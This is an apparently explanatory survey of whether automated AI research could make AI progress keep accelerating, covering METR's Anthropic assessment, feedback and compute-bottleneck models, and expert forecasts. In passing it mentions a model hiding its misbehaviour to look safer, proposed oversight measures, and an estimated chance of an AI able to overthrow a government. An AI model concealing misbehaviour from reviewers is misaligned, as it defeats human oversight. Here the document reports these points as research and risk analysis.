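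The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

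#### Other causes of faster progress

AI progress can speed up even if research agents contribute nothing. The most obvious cause is faster growth in computing power. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

Progress can also become easier for a while. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes some of the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning, which gave companies a new way to improve their models. A company's models improve faster while it shifts its training budget to a more productive method, but this source of acceleration ends when little of the budget is left to shift.

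A total can also accelerate without any of its parts speeding up, if the faster-growing parts become a larger share of it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total. For example, if one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

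Different measures of progress can also disagree. OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, recently broke from its trend, but the ECI and another capability index, the MCI, did not. In December 2026, METR researchers hypothesized that this could be because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Many benchmarks reward long reasoning, but perplexity doesn't test it, so a model could improve more on one measure than on the other.

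METR tentatively judges that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone would have multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.7. With the estimate of 1.4 for all developers, the same share would give only 1.3. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so the figure is much weaker public evidence than the AECI trend.

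#### Why researchers might be ten times as fast

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than a factor of two, because progress comes from both larger training runs and better software, and researchers mainly affect the software. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, calculates that if training runs and software each normally contribute half, software must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If software contributes two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

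Software progress in turn depends on both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing grows as before, then

speed of software progress = √(speed of researchers)

so researchers must be 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and faster research uses them up sooner. A factor of 10 here means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams are harder to coordinate.

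The estimate is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report, but this is weak confirmation because the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that experiments and researchers' work matter equally. Under the square-root rule, which gives researchers' work a weight of 0.5, researchers would have to be 6.3 times as fast for software to improve 2.5 times as fast. With a weight of 0.7, they would have to be only 3.7 times as fast.

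### What companies measure and publish

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures in March 2026 to track automated AI research and its effects. They recommend using several together, because none is reliable alone. Companies and outside groups now publish at least partial versions of these:

| Proposed measure | What is now public |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | METR's time horizons, and OpenAI's success rates on internal tasks |
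| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | METR's developer trials and fixed-task pilot |
| Staff surveys | Results from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| How researchers spend their time | OpenAI's figures for its own staff |
| How companies divide their computing | Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour | OpenAI's comparison of agent use with labour costs, which covers part of it |

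Most of OpenAI's contributions come from a November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), which adds counts of code changes and experiments, and OpenAI's ECI scores. All of these describe how much AI the company uses or how much its researchers produce. Chan and colleagues also want companies to measure oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research. They suggest recording how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what agents are allowed to do, and how many errors human reviewers miss. Counting missed errors would take the most work, because someone has to recheck finished projects.

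They also ask companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research. Safety research may benefit less because its results are harder to score. An agent can measure whether a model has become faster, but a model that hides its misbehaviour can look safer than it is.

Some of this information would help competitors, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share it only with auditors or governments. METR assessed Anthropic in roughly this way. It saw internal data on staff numbers and training compute, and published its conclusions without most of the supporting evidence.

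## Would automated research make AI progress keep accelerating?

Research agents could speed up AI progress to a new, steady pace, or they could make it keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI must speed up research more than using up the easy ideas slows it down. There must also be enough computing power to test the agents' ideas.

### Partial automation

If AI makes 80% of research work ten times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged, the total time falls to

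0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28

of what it was, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the rest would take as long as before, and research could never go more than five times as fast.

| Share of the work automated | Speed-up if AI does it ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

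A better AI speeds up research only a little while people still do a fifth of the work, but a great deal once they do only a hundredth. Researchers can also move to the tasks AI can't do. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) points out that if AI handled 95% of the tasks, researchers could all work on the other 5%, which would then get 20 times as much effort as today.

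Companies are still far from fully automating AI research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, by the podcaster Patel (2026), cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If that 26% took no time and Claude helped with nothing else, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Claude also assists with work that people lead, so the true speedup could be higher.

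### The feedback model

Partial automation sets a limit at any one moment. To see whether progress would keep accelerating, economists use a model in which better software feeds back into research. In the version that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from,

growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

apart from a constant that sets the units. A is the level of AI software. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much useful work. E is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers.

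The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

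If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Eth and Davidson illustrate both cases with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and every doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers.

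| Doubling | AI researchers | Slowing case: papers needed | Time | Accelerating case: papers needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling, and slows down otherwise. In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to only eight months however many doublings there are, so efficiency would become infinite within that time. Real progress would hit a physical limit first, but the model doesn't predict where. Eth and Davidson call sustained acceleration on fixed hardware a "software intelligence explosion".

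Even if each doubling takes longer than the last, progress can still be fast for a while. With λ = 1, λ/β = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in ten months, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from software and hardware combined. If λ/β is 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

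The ratio λ/β determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the ratio is still 2, but each doubling takes 84% as long as the last, so growth accelerates less sharply when more work is duplicated.

#### Estimates of λ/β

The ratio λ/β equals the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. When both grow steadily, researchers can estimate it by dividing one growth rate by the other. Tadepalli estimates that AI models became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at reaching a given level of performance, while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale those rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and

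0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Tadepalli lists this figure alongside earlier estimates from several fields:

| Field | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range is entirely above 1. Eth and Davidson also cite 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, though these fields are less similar to language models.

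Eth and Davidson's best guess is between 1 and 4. This is higher than most of the measured values because efficiency figures leave out new abilities, and because gains from better training multiply with gains from better use of a finished model. However, the historical data come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. To allow for this, they lower their range to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. They put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming AI can already do all AI research, hardware stays fixed and society doesn't intervene.

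#### When AI can't yet do everything

The simple model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does per chip on those tasks.

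Progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If efficiency alone improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, as in the partial automation table. If capability alone improves, the same AI labour has to spread over more tasks. In this model, AI never takes over every task, but an explosion can still occur if the share left to people shrinks quickly enough.

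Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. If research hours are spread across long and short tasks as they are in METR's test set, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to larger training runs. The resulting ratio for capability, which also has to exceed 1, is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

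Efficiency, at 1.07, is much closer to the threshold. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the published ranges, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen. A more informative result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two ratios in 80% of the draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws where efficiency grew slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest.

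METR's newer figures therefore change the result less than one might expect. Tadepalli assumed that time horizons double every 131 days, and METR has since reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. The shorter doubling time raises the capability ratio, which was already high enough, but doesn't change the efficiency ratio. Better data on how quickly models are getting cheaper to run would do more to resolve the question than another jump in time horizons.

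### Computing as a second input

Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips those researchers need for experiments, which many sceptics of an explosion expect to be the bottleneck.

Let L be research labour, from people or AI, and K the computing available for experiments. If both start at 1 and have equal weights, a common formula for the effort they produce together is

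E = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, extra labour is useless without extra computing. At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to

E = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

If K stays at 1 while labour grows without limit, 1/L shrinks to zero and E approaches 2. An unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would only double effective effort, because they would spend their time waiting for experiments.

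| Research labour, L | E at σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.8 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit | No limit |

When σ is above 1, there is no ceiling. At σ = 2, E = (½√K + ½√L)², which keeps growing with L whatever K is. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(K × L), the square-root rule that Cotra used. This has no ceiling either, but with K fixed, a tenfold increase in labour raises effort only 3.2-fold.

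Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine this formula with the feedback model. In the notation used here, the conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware are:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ/β above 1 |
| σ = 1, equal weights | λ/β above 2 |
| σ below 1 | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

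The middle condition is already hard to meet, since every central estimate in the earlier table is below 2. Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible because, if it held, progress would have accelerated explosively even with a constant number of human researchers.

Even with a ceiling, progress can accelerate for a while before the system gets near it. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 0.3, which are favourable to an explosion. At σ = 0.8, software grows about 35% faster than at the start once it has improved tenfold, but its growth rate is almost back to its initial value by a thousandfold improvement. At σ = 2, the growth rate after a thousandfold improvement is 34 times its initial value.

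### The argument over computing limits

Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett as one reason to expect limits from computing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an Epoch AI post arguing that if labour and computing are complements (σ below 1), acceleration from software can last only until computing becomes the bottleneck. How far progress gets before then depends on how strongly the two complement each other. In one example from Forethought, σ is about 0.83 and software progress can never exceed roughly 30 times its current pace, which would still be an enormous speed-up compared with a limit of two times.

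History gives some support to the sceptics. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a team from the University of Chicago's XLab, which found that researchers needed a lot of computing both to develop the largest past advances in algorithms and to confirm that they worked. An explosion on fixed hardware would need discoveries of that size without the growth in computing that came with earlier ones.

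Eth and Davidson mainly reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new training method halves the compute needed for every run, the same chips can do twice as many runs. K then grows along with L, and the ceiling disappears even at σ = 0.5, since doubling both inputs always doubles effort. This argument holds only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. If the best models keep growing and useful experiments have to grow with them, the freed compute goes into larger experiments instead of more of them.

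Eth and Davidson also expect abundant AI labour to get more out of each experiment. Automated researchers could check code for bugs before a run, stop the run as soon as the answer is clear, and compare the result with everything already known. They could also rely more on small runs, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known training method will perform at scale is easier than discovering which new method will perform best at that scale.

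New models take months to train, which could be another bottleneck. Companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and every later one takes 75% as long as the one before, all the runs together take no more than eight months. If each takes 90% as long, the limit is 20 months. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. But efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models, so progress would also accelerate less.

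Hardware won't stay fixed, though. With σ = 0.5, doubling the computing power for experiments doubles the ceiling on research effort, and Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. If computing were the limit, AI progress would therefore depend on the growth of data centres, which is already fast.

### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how much computing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought per employee. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy much more of it per employee if it can easily replace people with computing, and hardly any more if it can't. In their formula, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing raises computing per employee by σ%.

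They got two incompatible estimates of the elasticity from the same 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. The first, based on total computing, was 2.58, well above 1. The second, based on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Both can come out of the same data. Suppose a company's wages stay constant, the price of computing falls to a tenth, and the company uses 100 times as much computing per researcher. Computing per researcher has risen by two factors of ten while its price relative to wages has fallen by one, so σ = 2. But suppose the largest models now also take 100 times as much computing to train. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much as before, and the company still runs the same number per researcher. The higher cost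 has not led it to replace any experiments with labour, so σ = 0.

The two estimates therefore differ in what they count as an experiment. The first is closer to the truth if researchers can learn what they need from runs of a fixed size, and the second is closer if their runs must grow with the largest models. In the second case, better software wouldn't relieve the shortage, because it would make the experiments and the full-scale models more efficient by the same proportion.

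The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing at every company, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that ratio would matter only if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption also makes the number of full-size experiments the same every year, which Whitfill and Wu warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees.

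The first estimate isn't stable either. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. Values just below the threshold of 1, such as 0.89, rule out an endless explosion but would allow a very large one. With equal weights, 0.89 would still put the ceiling on effort above 300.

AI companies' spending on computing is also a reason to doubt very low values of σ. At σ = 0.5, adding computing can at most double research effort if the number of researchers is fixed, and the same limit applies to adding researchers with fixed computing. These companies have greatly increased their computing per researcher. If σ were that low, most of the extra computing would have been nearly useless for research, and it would be odd that they kept buying it.

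Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity more directly. A company could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress, though a trial lasting a few months might miss advances that appear only at full scale.

### Where test-time scaling enters

L can rise if there are more AI researchers or if each one gets better. Test-time scaling can make them better, but it uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats computing for AI researchers and computing for experiments as separate inputs, and a shortage of either can hold back progress.

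Suppose a company has 100 chips for research, with 10 running its agents and 90 running experiments. Suppose also that each doubling of reasoning makes the agents' labour 1.5 times as valuable. Relative to the starting point, effective effort would be:

| Chips for reasoning | Chips for experiments | Effort at σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
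| 40 | 60 | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 1.33 |

The first doubling helps in every column, because it takes only a ninth of the experiments. The second hurts at σ = 0.5, and the third hurts in every column. Test-time scaling can therefore give research a one-off boost, but the company can't keep repeating it on fixed hardware.

The figure of 1.5 is an assumption, and the true value must depend on the task. It should be higher where a reliable verifier can pick out the best candidate than in open-ended research. Tadepalli's model also treats quality and cost as interchangeable within a task, so a cheap AI can match a brilliant one by doing enough work. This assumption is more realistic for work on kernels than for choosing a research question.

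Making test-time scaling more efficient avoids the trade-off between reasoning and experiments. AutoTTS cut reasoning by about 70% without making results worse when voting on short answers. If a research agent could do the same, reasoning that now takes 20 chips would fit on about six, leaving the other 14 for experiments. Research agents may save less than that.

If AI researchers needed very little compute to run, a company could move almost all its chips to experiments. If it had been splitting its chips evenly between the two, this would double K and raise the ceiling at σ = 0.5 from 2 to 4. When experiments are the bottleneck, no saving on reasoning can contribute more than this.

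### Current forecasts

Forecasters disagree mainly about how strong the feedback is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation that Patel (2026) published on 27 November, Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10% to 20% chance of a powerful software feedback loop within three years. Erdil meant a loop that continues through many orders of magnitude with fixed computing power and perhaps produces ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to justify a higher figure, and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation.

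Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and expects progress to then speed up enough to remove current weaknesses, such as the large amounts of data models need to learn. Patel reports that both considered the difference between their probabilities fairly small. They agreed that a serious plan is needed even at the lower probability.

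Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, holds a view closer to Kokotajlo's. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one in three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, according to Chan and colleagues.

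These estimates aren't directly comparable, because Erdil's includes the chance that AI research isn't automated in time, while Eth and Davidson's 30% to 60% is conditional on it already being automated. For example, if there were a 40% chance of full automation within three years, and a 45% chance of an explosion after it, the combined chance would be 18%, which is within Erdil's range. The probability also depends on how large an explosion is meant. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a summary of a 2025 paper, Davidson gives a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, but only a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

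#### Mathematics as a preview

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The forecast changed mainly because of progress in mathematics, where models went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

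Patel accepts that these systems are much better at solving well-defined problems than at asking new questions, but argues that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new theory can be worth more than a long list of solved conjectures. AI companies want better models and will use a method even if nobody can explain it. Patel also thinks researchers could have made many advances long before they did. The researcher Sholto Douglas has argued that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

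One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work of building advanced AI lies in turning vague goals into scores that a system can't cheat. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good scores already exist, such as a model's error in predicting unseen text and the speed at which it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also helped fund a study of models' initial training on large bodies of text. The study found that better data explained more of the progress since 2019 than better model designs did. Much of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

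This answers only part of the objection, because an exact score can still take a lot of computing to obtain. A computer can check a formal proof without any experiment, but measuring the prediction error of a full-size model requires training it, and small runs are an imperfect substitute. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can supply the ideas, which raises L, but it is weak evidence about K or σ. Someone with Erdil's doubts could accept that evidence and still expect computing to limit the acceleration.

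#### How past forecasts did

Most forecasts of recent AI progress were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts' forecasts were closer but still too low. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers would have done well to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18.

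| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

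The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like those of the Millennium Prize. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd explains some of these errors. After progress sped up in 2024, many forecasters, including Todd, expected it to slow partway back to the older trend. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. On the steep part of the curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb quickly.

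This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence for an explosion. Most of the measures in the table test tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Forecasters can also underestimate a steady trend and still be right about whether progress will accelerate once AI does the research.

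*AI 2027* is a useful comparison because it predicted unusually fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75% in July 2026. Todd cites a range of 70% to 90%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further, before counting any speed-up from AI research agents. The grades so far cover only the period before the takeoff, so they don't test the scenario's assumptions about how much automated AI research would speed up further AI research.
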